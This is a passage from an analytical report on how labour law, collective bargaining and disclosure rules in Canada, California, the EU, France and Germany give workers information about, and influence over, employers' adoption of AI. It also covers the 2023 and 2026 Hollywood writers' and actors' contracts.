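Unions elsewhere are trying to obtain similar information through bargaining. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that a three-member arbitration board refused the request on 17 August 2026, in an award covering 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. The board held that the existing clause on technological change was broad enough to cover AI, and it considered the proposed duty too onerous. According to Global News, the board reasoned that AI in high-tech equipment is "ubiquitous", that third parties often guard it as intellectual property, and that hospitals would find it "nearly impossible" to give notice of every anticipated use.

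The board's objection to the union's wording was reasonable. A new scanner may use AI to sharpen images, and a routine update may add AI to software the hospital already owns. A hospital could unknowingly breach a duty to report every such use. The duty would also produce a list so long that a union representative could not pick out the one system that threatened jobs, which would break the chain at the second step.

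But the objection applies only to a notice that covers everything. A hospital that buys software to draw up rotas, monitor staff or take over clerical work can report the software's purpose and the jobs affected without revealing how the vendor built it. The AI Act takes a similarly narrow approach, requiring employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The notice would not need a new procedure, because the expired central agreement, reproduced in Hawkesbury and District General Hospital's *Collective Agreement* (2026), already provides for a labour-management committee that meets every two months.

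The board's two reasons are also hard to reconcile. If the existing clause covers changes involving AI, hospitals must already be able to recognise at least some of those changes, so the clause can be easier to comply with only if it requires notice less often or later. For example, one hospital clause in Law Insider's library of contract terms requires notice of changes that the hospital "has decided to introduce" and that will significantly alter employees' status. Under such wording, a union would hear about a plan only after the decision, and might hear nothing about a monitoring tool that left everyone's job intact.

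The award is limited evidence about information rights in general, because Ontario's hospital workers cannot strike over a new agreement and an arbitrator settles the terms instead. The Ontario Hospital Association's *Ontario hospitals warn that labour disruption risks patient care* (2026) defends that system as a protection for patients. These arbitrators usually try to reproduce what the two sides might have agreed, and they are cautious about adding new rights. A legislature could write a better clause, and a union could seek one in the next round of bargaining.

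Another Ontario dispute suggests why unions want advance notice. The union at the province's workplace insurance board complains that management will neither confirm nor deny that it is developing a chatbot to deal with injured workers. The union also reports, in a release carried by Business News This Week (*OCEU Launches Campaign Warning of AI-Run WSIB Future*), that members have had to correct errors in AI-generated policy numbers and dates while the board cuts 566 positions. This is the union's account, and the cuts may have other causes. If the account is accurate, staff are helping to improve a system without knowing how their employer intends to use it.

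### Layoff notices and summaries of training data

Some information goes to the public as well as to the people directly affected. California's SB 951, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It builds on an existing duty to give sixty days' notice of a mass layoff, a closure or a distant relocation. The duty applies to workplaces that have employed at least 75 people within the past year, and a mass layoff means laying off at least 50 employees within thirty days.

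The notice goes to the affected employees, the state's Employment Development Department, the local workforce board, and the chief elected official of each city and county involved. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must add certain facts if AI or other automation replacing jobs caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part":

- the number of layoffs substantially due to automation, with their occupations and locations;
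- the job functions that the employer will automate;
- the category or type of technology.

The department must publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly total for the state. In its analysis, *SB 951* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the notices were needed because policymakers lacked reliable data on how technology contributes to layoffs, hiring freezes and the permanent loss of occupations.

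The signed law mainly addresses layoffs. A company that stops recruiting junior accountants and waits for older ones to retire doesn't have to notify anyone. An earlier version would have covered some of this. In April, the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026) described a bill that required employers to give ninety days' notice, barred them from discharging affected workers during that time, and made them report disruption to hiring. The final law replaces the hiring notices with a report on AI and hiring, which the department must give the legislature by 1 January 2028.

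Employers will also decide for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause. A company might blame AI for layoffs that falling sales would have caused anyway in order to impress investors, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. The quarterly totals may therefore reflect what employers choose to report as much as what AI has done. A notice has to give only the type of technology, so the public may learn that "generative AI" replaced 300 customer-service workers without learning whose model the employer used. The law will help workers plan and legislators see trends, but it puts little direct pressure on frontier developers.

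The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists the main public datasets and the largest sources of material the company scraped from the web. Large developers have to list the top ten per cent of domains by the amount of content taken.

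A national newspaper could use such a list to support a demand for payment. An illustrator with a small website probably won't find the site listed, and even the newspaper won't learn which articles the developer copied or what they contributed to the model. In the example of the hundred publishers, some would learn from a summary that they had a reason to negotiate, but the developer could still play them off against one another.

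### Trade secrets and facts that the employer doesn't have

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors or help people cheat. For example, a driver who knew exactly how Uber detects fraud might find it easier to commit. These concerns justify withholding some details, such as source code or the precise threshold for an investigation. They are much weaker reasons for refusing to tell a worker which of her trips looked fraudulent or whether a rating affects her pay.

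The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in terms the person can understand, so a complex formula is not enough. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. This protects companies somewhat better than the Amsterdam ruling as Eurofound summarises it, but they still cannot make that judgement themselves.

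Representatives can also receive information in confidence. Spanish works councillors have a duty of secrecy, and an employer may, in exceptional cases, withhold a commercial secret whose disclosure could seriously harm the business. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to disclose more, but the council may then be unable to show the workers it represents why it accepted or opposed a system.

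The employer may also not have the information. Marciniak observes that a decision is harder to contest when different companies along a chain of contracts hold the data, the model's documentation and the technical expertise. If an employer uses a recruitment product that a software firm has built on a frontier developer's model, the employer knows which applications it submitted, the software firm knows the instructions it wrote, and the developer knows how it trained and tested the model. A rejected applicant can usually question only the employer.

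SB 947 partly avoids this problem because it requires little disclosure, and an employer can describe an employee's own data without knowing how the vendor's model works. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them, and suppliers of high-risk systems to give instructions to deployers. Neither duty gives a works council a right to question the developer. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence in some product liability cases, but only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

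A duty on employers could still be useful by giving them a reason to demand answers from vendors before buying. The Ontario board treated vendors' secrecy as a reason to refuse the union's proposal, but 57 hospitals that needed the same facts for the same notice could require vendors to disclose them in their purchasing contracts. A vendor who wanted their business might well agree to state what a product does and which staff data it uses. A frontier developer may have less reason to agree, given Galbraith's exception for strong demand.

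Even the developer of a language model can't reliably explain why the model ranked one applicant below another, though it can describe how it trained the model and how often the model failed a test. If asked, the model will give a plausible explanation that may not match the process behind its answer. Disclosure rules can require records of the system's inputs and outputs, and evidence of how it performs across many cases. An employer that must give a true reason for a dismissal and can't get one from the system may have to base the decision on something else.

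Outsiders also struggle to check what developers publish. Marciniak notes that research groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. The public must then rely on the developer's own account.

### Staff who disclose risks

Employees of AI developers can reveal facts that outsiders would not know to ask for. They may have seen a failed safety test, or know that managers overruled a warning. They also risk losing their jobs, and sometimes valuable shares, if they speak out.

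California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes a billion dollars of damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep whoever uses it informed of progress.

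This protection is narrow. It centres on staff with safety responsibilities, although an engineer or a salesperson may come across the same danger. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists, so the public learns of the risk only if an official or the company decides to publish it. Excluding journalists may be sensible when a disclosure describes how to misuse a model, but it is harder to justify when the disclosure reveals that executives ignored a warning.

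The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader about who can report and to whom. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. The AI Act extends the directive to cover reports of AI Act breaches. But many of the people with the most important knowledge work in the United States. The directive also protects only reports of breaches of EU law, and a dangerous decision may not break EU law.

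Much of what other affected parties would want to know falls outside both laws. An employee who finds evidence that her company illegally copied books can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality to the authorities. But a forecast that the next model will let customers dismiss half their accountants is neither evidence of illegality nor a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so neither law would protect her for reporting it. The accountants might have years to prepare if they saw that forecast, while SB 951 would give them sixty days' notice.

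## Rights to be consulted about AI at work

Several French works councils have delayed AI systems for months by using their right to be consulted, although the employer still makes the final decision. German works councils also have co-determination rights on some subjects, and a conciliation committee settles disputes.

### One software purchase in France

Staff in two business units of CS Group France, an IT company with 2,241 employees, used a program called WHOZ to record their skills and generate CVs. The licence was due to end on 7 November 2025, and management planned to replace WHOZ with two programs that use AI, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. The works council objected, and the dispute led to an interim order from a court outside Paris, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026).

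Under the French Labour Code, a purchase like this should go through six steps:

1. The employer consults the works council before it decides to introduce a new technology or to make a major change to working conditions.
2. It gives the council precise written information. If the council thinks something is missing, it can ask a judge to order disclosure, though the request does not by itself extend the council's deadline.
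3. The council may appoint an expert to study the technology. The employer normally pays 80 per cent of the fee and the council pays the rest.
4. The council gives its opinion within one month, or two if it has appointed an expert. If it stays silent, the law counts its opinion as negative.
5. The employer decides. It may reject the council's opinion, but it must give reasons.
6. If the employer skips the consultation, the council can ask a judge to order one, suspend the technology in the meantime and set a daily penalty.

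CS Group informed its council but did not consult it. Managers presented the two programs at a meeting on 17 September 2025. The council asked for a consultation, an expert and a pause the same day, and sued two months later. The company held the programs back until the court ruled.

Managers argued that nothing important was changing, since WHOZ already used AI, the new programs had similar functions, and staff would remain free not to use them. The judge accepted that WHOZ used AI and found no substantial difference in functions, but she ordered a consultation because the company planned to use the new programs differently. WHOZ had covered two business units and was not used in individual reviews. The replacements would cover the whole workforce and supply data for annual reviews, project staffing and training plans. Managers had also told the council that adoption was "inevitable", which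 weakened their argument that use was optional.

The judge suspended both programs until the consultation had taken place. If CS Group disobeyed, it would owe €500 a day for not consulting and another €500 a day for not suspending the programs, starting a month after it received the order and continuing for at most 90 days. The most it could owe was €90,000, or about €40 per employee. That penalty alone would not deter a large company, but obstructing a works council is also a criminal offence in France. The judge declined to rule on the expert because the council had used the wrong procedure for that request. More than four months after asking, the council had won the right to begin a consultation and might still have to go back to court for its expert.

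The delay probably gave the council some leverage. WHOZ's licence had expired, so the two business units presumably had no such program while the case continued. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns employers that even a properly run consultation can delay an AI project by one month, or two with an expert. Waiting makes it worse for the company not to reach a deal, so the council could offer a quick opinion in return for a promise to keep the skills profiles out of appraisals. An employer that can keep its old system running loses much less by waiting and has less reason to agree.

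### Pilots, updates and voluntary tools

French employers have tried several arguments for introducing AI without a consultation. The law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* describes a company that told its works council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation and sued in June. Management opened one in September, but the council went back to court in November because staff were already using the applications. The company replied that this was only a trial. On 14 February 2025, the court at Nanterre held that the trial was a first stage of deployment and suspended the applications until the consultation ended.

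Other judges have since ruled on similar disputes, with mixed results.

| Court and date | AI system | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | Several applications in a "pilot" | Suspended | The pilot was already a first deployment |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Generative AI at two trade-press publishers | Suspended | New technology that could affect working conditions |
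| Paris, 2 September 2025 | Platform for generative AI at France Télévisions | Suspended | New technology with possible effects on all staff |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | New version of a chatbot at France Télévisions | No consultation needed | The update mainly added topics and documents |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Skills software at CS Group | Suspended | Wider use, including in annual reviews |
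| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Four-month voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed | Temporary trial with no specific effect on jobs |

The Créteil order was the first of these orders to rest expressly on the introduction of new technology, according to CMS's *L’IA suspendue*. *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, by the journalists' union SNJ, names the companies as Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, which publish *L'Usine Nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*.

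The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) explains that ground more fully. Until 2018 the Labour Code required consultation only for major projects likely to affect matters such as jobs, pay or training. The current text mentions the introduction of new technologies without that condition, so the judge held that consultation is required if the technology could affect workers. She applied this to MedIAGen, a platform through which staff of the public broadcaster France Télévisions could use commercial AI models and build assistants for their own tasks. Some 800 people had been using it since spring 2024. Management said that the platform was optional and only provided a safe way to do what staff were already doing on public AI sites. The judge still suspended its deployment, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months.

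She treated the broadcaster's personnel chatbot, Raiponse, differently. The council had given an opinion on the first version in 2022. The second used a large language model, which let it give longer and more personal answers. The council feared that a wrong answer might lead employees to give up something they were entitled to. The judge replied that this risk already existed, because the old version had answered only about 85 per cent of questions correctly.

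That reasoning is open to doubt, because an error rate doesn't measure how convincing the errors are. An employee who would ignore an irrelevant reply from an older chatbot may believe a wrong answer that is fluent and personalised. If other courts follow the ruling, a company could consult once about a simple system and later replace its underlying technology without consulting again.

The council had also asked for many documents, including the contracts with AI suppliers, the terms for updating the models, the logic behind the chatbot's answers, and studies of the effect on jobs and workload. The judge refused to order the disclosure of any of them. She considered the request premature for MedIAGen, because a council must first enter the consultation and then show what is missing. A well-advised council can do that, but its one- or two-month consultation period will be running in the meantime.

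The Copilot ruling leaves employers a way to start an AI trial without consulting. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*, the judge held that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk and that the feared job losses were hypothetical. The council had argued that the trial was a major change to working conditions. It might have done better by relying on the new-technology rule, though CMS doubts it. CMS accepts that a council could demand consultation if a trial went on so long that it effectively decided whether the tool would be adopted.

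These are all interim orders by lower courts, and France's highest court could disagree. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* finds that judges have mostly sided with works councils on whether employers must consult them, but less clearly on whether the councils may appoint an expert, and that some of the judges' reasoning is legally questionable.

### Co-determination in Germany

In Germany, section 90 of the Works Constitution Act also requires employers to tell the works council about plans to use AI and to discuss the effects with it early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plans.

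Section 87 goes further by requiring an employer to get the works council's agreement before it introduces or uses technology meant to monitor employees' behavior or performance. German courts have long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A German employer that bought the software in the CS Group case would probably need the council's agreement, because managers could use the profiles to judge individual employees. The employer would also need the council's approval under Section 94 for any general criteria for assessing staff.

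The council can consult an expert if it shows that it needs one. Since 2021, the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on details such as who the expert is. The employer pays, according to a guide by the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources.

If the council and the employer cannot agree on a matter in Section 87, either can take it to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss it again and hold a second vote that includes the chair, who therefore usually has the deciding vote. The committee's ruling takes the place of an agreement between the two sides.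 It must consider the interests of both the business and the employees, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the committee's powers. The employer pays for the proceedings.

Suppose a German employer wants to use the skills profiles for staffing and appraisals, and the council wants neither. The committee might let managers search the profiles for a suitable engineer but forbid their use in annual reviews. A French employer could consult, hear the same objection and use the profiles in reviews anyway. The German employer has to wait for an agreement or a ruling. It also can't escape an agreement by letting it expire, because the terms on such matters continue until a new agreement replaces them.

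The council doesn't have a complete veto either. A conciliation committee may approve the software over its objections, and the Act forbids works councils to organise strikes. The list in Section 87 also deals more with monitoring than with job losses, so a German council has more control over whether software scores employees than over whether it replaces them. If AI leaves employees without the skills for their changed jobs, the council shares in decisions about retraining. In a major reorganisation, a conciliation committee can usually impose a plan to compensate those who lose their jobs, but it cannot prohibit the redundancies.

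In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered how far the monitoring rule extends. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), had published guidelines allowing staff to use ChatGPT at work. The law firm Littler explains that employees had to open private accounts at their own expense and use them through a web browser. The group works council considered this a gross violation of its rights and asked the court to order the employer to block ChatGPT.

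The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under the rules on employee conduct, monitoring or health protection, Employment Law Worldview reports. According to Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because use was voluntary and took place entirely in the browser. The employer held no record of the conversations, though OpenAI might.

This exception may be narrower than it looks, because private accounts put company information where the company can't control it. France Télévisions built MedIAGen for that reason, after noticing that more and more staff were visiting AI sites on work computers. A German employer that provided company accounts to protect its information might be able to see who used them and how often, and the monitoring rule could then apply. Employers that care about confidentiality thus have a reason to choose company accounts, which could give the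 council a say.

Only about 40 per cent of German workers have a works council to exercise these rights, although workplaces with at least five employees can elect one, as Jäger and Schoefer report in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026). The more completely a company replaces local supervisors with software, the harder it becomes for its workers to set up a council where they work. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes a March 2025 ruling in which the Cologne Regional Labour Court held that a delivery area without local managers cannot elect its own council, and that instructions from an app did not count as management. Riders in such an area may still belong to a larger unit with a council.

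### The Platform Work Directive and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists its main duties. National law must presume that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Platforms may not leave a dismissal to an algorithm, and they must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. They may not track people off duty, monitor their private conversations or predict whether they will join a union. They must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these automated systems. The Brussels Times notes that workers can also have a human review significant decisions. Representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for one.

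Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight of the 27 states, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can now start proceedings against states that missed the deadline. In 2025 such proceedings led the EU's Court of Justice to fine Germany €34 million for implementing the Whistleblower Directive late. But they take time, and workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have asked.

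The directive does not cover an office worker or a nurse whose employer uses similar software. The Commission intends to fill part of this gap with a Quality Jobs Act. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that a second consultation with unions and employers ran until 28 September 2026 and covered algorithmic management, including transparency and limits on monitoring. In November Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible vice-president, still hoped that the Commission would adopt the Act in early December. Adoption would make the Act a formal proposal, which the European Parliament and national governments would still have to negotiate.

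The labour-law scholars Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, writing in Social Europe, argue that the Act should go beyond information and consultation. Employers and unions have traditionally negotiated over working time, performance targets and discipline. If an employer buys software with choices on these subjects already built in, those choices look like technical necessities by the time workers are consulted. Asking workers to comment shortly before installation then gives them no meaningful influence. Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over whether and how such systems are introduced, how they are designed and how they are later modified, with access to independent experts. They propose joint committees for workers who have no union.

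The CS Group case supports much of this argument. Managers presented the replacements seven weeks before the old licence expired, and by the time of the hearing the company had contracts for both. French law requires consultation earlier, before management has made up its mind, but a council often learns of a project only after that point. Even so, "no meaningful influence" is too strong. The council could no longer affect which products the company considered, but the company had not made a final decision on how to use the data in appraisals, and a suspension gave it a reason to compromise.

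### Effects on pay, productivity and investment

An OECD experiment, described in Anna Milanez's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, offers some support for consulting workers about the design of algorithmic management systems. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of one, in which researchers varied the settings to change productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on versions that they judged would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

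The participants' judgement is weaker evidence than output measured over a year of real use, and Milanez recommends repeating the method with more people, industries and countries. German firms with works councils are also used to such discussions. An employer that resents the process, or plans to use the system to cut staff, might not reach the same agreement.

Economists have better data on a different right, the election of worker representatives to company boards. A German supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives and takes part in decisions such as major investments. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied an abrupt change in the law in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2020). Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 were permanently obliged to reserve a third of the seats on this board for workers' representatives. Those founded on or after that date had this obligation only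 if they had more than 500 employees.

Jäger and colleagues used social security records to compare companies founded in the two years before the date with those founded in the two years after. They checked their results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. This design avoids the common problem that companies choosing to involve their workers may differ in many other ways from those that don't.

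Worker representation raised a company's pay by an estimated 0.4 to 2.3 per cent, after allowing for who worked there, but none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. The main comparisons ruled out an increase above 4 per cent. Workers' share of the company's income did not rise measurably. Companies with worker representatives also had more capital, contrary to the hold-up theory, and produced 2 to 8 per cent more value per worker.

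In Finland, a 1991 law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with those that had 50 to 149. Jäger and Schoefer summarise the result as a small rise in pay and a larger one in productivity, without harm to investment or company survival. Their chart shows that workers in both groups earned around 5 per cent more than the average worker in 1991. By 1997, this premium had fallen to about 2 per cent in the larger companies and to zero in the smaller ones. Finland went through a severe recession in those years, so the comparison is valid only if the recession affected both groups similarly.

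Finnish companies and workers negotiate the form of worker representation, and they often agree only to exchange information, which gives workers little formal power. This makes the Finnish study more relevant to consultation than the German one. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that such arrangements may raise productivity and make jobs more secure even if they don't give workers much more power over wages. In a broader study, they and Shakked Noy examined ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income or economic growth. The margins of error were wide, so the reforms may have had moderate effects in either direction.

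Jäger and Schoefer give three explanations for the small effects. Workers' representatives are almost always a minority on the board and can be outvoted. Many European companies already involve their staff informally. Industry-wide pay agreements and labour regulation may also have dealt with problems that board representation would otherwise address.

The studies give little reason to expect that a legal right to be heard will by itself move much money from companies to workers. They are also evidence against the fear that companies will stop investing once workers have a voice. But both results may occur because representatives whom shareholders can outvote are too weak to demand a large share of an investment's returns. A right strong enough to raise wages by 10 per cent might also affect investment more. In the Freeman–Lazear model, too, workers' share grows as their council gains power,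 but the total being shared eventually shrinks.

Average pay also doesn't capture everything workers want from a say over AI. If a works council prevents managers from using skills profiles in appraisals, employees may feel safer recording honestly what they can't do, even though their wages may not change. The German study doesn't measure such effects, and its design cannot isolate works councils' effect on wages. It is therefore stronger evidence about boards than about works councils, which are the bodies that usually deal with software.

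### What the employer cannot decide

An employer that introduces a language model decides who uses it, which company data it can access, whether managers see individual usage records and whether its output counts in appraisals. A works council can influence all these choices. The developer decides how to train the model, how it behaves, what it can do and when to withdraw it, and the council has no right to be heard on those decisions.

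France Télévisions told the judge in Paris that it could not suspend the new version of Raiponse because the supplier had stopped maintaining the old one on 28 February 2025. She did not need to rule on this because she had found that the update required no consultation. If she had found that it did, the council would have been giving its opinion on a change that the supplier had already forced. In its own case, CS Group relied on an email from a supplier, Napta, to show what both new programs did. The judge gave the email limited weight where it described Cornerstone Skills, another company's product.

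Ride-hailing and delivery platforms are a partial exception. Many of them design the software that assigns and evaluates work, so the Platform Work Directive requires the designer to consult. When a hospital or bank buys a frontier model, its works council can at most obtain settings that the developer offers or rules that the employer can set for the model's use.

Works councils can sometimes influence AI developers through the developers' customers. The CHRO Association advises companies in Germany to negotiate one master agreement on AI, with an addendum for each system, instead of negotiating separately over every tool. If many such agreements prohibited reports on individual employees' usage, a developer would have a commercial reason to let customers switch those reports off. It would have much less reason to withhold a model that could do the work of its customers' staff, because some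 customers would buy the model for that purpose.

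## Collective bargaining by workers

A French works council can delay new software, but it can't stop the employer from introducing it. A German council can take some disputes to a conciliation committee, but it may not organise a strike. Trade unions are usually allowed to strike, and they can put what they win into a contract.

An employer with a duty to bargain must meet the union and make a genuine effort to reach agreement, but it need not concede anything. If the talks fail, workers can lawfully strike. A signed agreement binds both sides, and in the United States an arbitrator normally settles disputes about what it requires. A credible strike threat makes failing to reach a deal worse for the employer. AI that can do the strikers' work weakens that threat, so workers may get better terms by negotiating before it can replace them.

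AI can produce substantial gains for workers and employers to negotiate over. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. A company with such a gain could pay the agents more, shorten their hours, take on more customers, or dismiss some agents and keep the savings. Marciniak counts workers' bargaining power among the factors that determine which of these happens.

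### Which AI decisions American employers must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". An employer may not change its practice on these mandatory subjects until the two sides reach an agreement or a deadlock. After a deadlock, it may impose its final offer. It can refuse to negotiate on other subjects. Congress left the list of mandatory subjects open, so the Supreme Court has had to decide which business decisions belong on it.

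The leading case for unions is *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964). A machinists' union had represented the maintenance workers at the company's plant in Emeryville, California, since 1937. To save money, the company gave their work to an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that it should have bargained with the union over that decision. According to Littler, a law firm that represents employers, an employer may have this duty even if it has nothing against the union, because contracting out deprives employees of their jobs. Fisher Phillips, another employers' law firm, points out that the ruling applies where contracting out leaves the basic operation of the business unchanged and involves no significant capital investment.

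Employers rely on *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), in which a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the roughly 35 people who worked there. The Court ruled that an employer need not bargain over closing part of its operation for purely economic reasons, as *Job Security, Managerial Prerogatives, and First National Maintenance* explains. The company still had to bargain over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay.

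During the 2023 writers' strike, Bloomberg Law's *Striking Hollywood Writers Have Few Options to Stop AI Creep* reported that the National Labor Relations Board had long required employers to bargain only over the effects of new technology. A factory could install robots without the union's permission, but it had to negotiate over new schedules and perhaps severance. By the time the two sides discuss effects, the employer has already made its decision, so the union can ask for more severance but has little chance of keeping workers employed.

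Kyriakoudes (2024) argues that replacing union members with AI resembles contracting out, and that employers should therefore have to bargain over the decision itself. The comparison is stronger for rented software than for robots. If a magazine replaces five copy-editors with a subscription to a language model, it invests almost no capital and keeps publishing the same magazine. It does so to save on wages, and a union could offer savings of its own. But in *Fibreboard* the company replaced one group of workers with another, and a court could decide that replacing workers with software is different. A magazine that stopped commissioning articles and became an AI search service would be closer to *First National Maintenance*.

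American unions, like German works councils, seem to have more say over monitoring than over job losses. The National Labor Relations Board has treated hidden cameras and drug tests as mandatory subjects of bargaining, so software that scores workers or recommends discipline is probably one too.

Many existing contracts contain a broad clause that reserves decisions to management, which can weaken the duty to bargain. Placeres (2024) reports that the National Labor Relations Board made it harder for employers to rely on such clauses in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, which overturned a standard from the first Trump administration. The Board's majority changes with the presidency, so the newer rule may not last, and a specific contract clause on AI protects unions better.

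### The Writers Guild from 2023 to 2026

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The guild wanted limits on AI, but the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

In their 2023 contract, Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI as well as meetings with the studios. Text from an AI system doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. The contract did not settle whether studios could let AI companies train models on scripts, but the guild reserved its right to argue that they couldn't.

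The guild returned to that question in 2026, when it reached a new contract without a strike. Under the contract, a studio that licenses scripts to train a generative AI system must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). The contract doesn't guarantee writers any payment.

The duty to notify also has several conditions:

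- the studio must receive compensation for the licence;
- the licence must go to a company that isn't affiliated with the studio;
- the AI system must be commercially available and open to the public;
- the purpose of the training must be to create new outputs.

The second condition could matter a great deal because the employers listed in the agreement include Amazon Studios and a production company owned by Apple, and both parent companies build AI models. If either parent trained a model on its own studio's scripts, the clause would apparently not require notice. The clause also sets no deadline for notice, so the guild may learn of a licence only after the studio has signed it.

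The guild had other priorities. According to WGA's summary for members, the main one was its health fund, which will receive at least an additional $321 million over the contract, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. Most minimum rates will rise by about 11 per cent in total over four years. The writers seem to have used much of their bargaining power on these terms, and the studios conceded little on training. Under the clause, the guild does learn who is buying scripts, which could help it ask for a share in the next round of bargaining.

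In the contract, the guild also waived its members' protection under a Californian law that requires employers to inform workers of their rights. This is the kind of waiver that SB 947 allows. The members probably lost little, and in return the studios promised their best efforts to hand out the state's notice.

### SAG-AFTRA and synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, negotiated with the same studios in 2026. Its contract distinguishes a digital replica, which reproduces a real performer, from a "synthetic", which looks like a human actor but depicts no identifiable person. The best-known synthetic is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Performers can refuse to let a studio use their replica or charge for it, but nobody holds those rights over a synthetic.

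Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask that producers who cast a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned for the role. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider this because they regarded synthetic performers as hypothetical. They agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". To use one, a producer must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer offers more than a replica of a real actor could.

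The contract does not define "significant additional value." If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) notes that damages need not be limited to what a human performer would have earned. Suppose a performer would have earned $10,000 and the union detects and proves half of all violations. If damages were capped at that amount, a producer who broke the rule would save $10,000 and pay at most $5,000 on average. An award of more than $20,000 would make the violation unprofitable. The summary mentions no minimum award, however, so deterrence depends on arbitrators, who have not yet decided such a case.

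Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a delay that a producer with a studio booked would want to avoid. Both points are plausible, though uncertainty will deter a cautious studio more than one that expects to win. Some members wanted tighter restrictions. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that the union can't call a strike over synthetics until 2030.

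Other terms are firmer. From July 2027, new productions will need a performer's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. When a producer uses a replica that the performer supplied, it must pay at least the day rate for a human actor. A studio also may not use a replica during a strike if using it requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. This last rule protects the union's leverage in 2030, because studios that could keep filming with replicas would have a much better fallback. It doesn't mention synthetics, which may be a more useful substitute by then.

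### The arbitration at Politico

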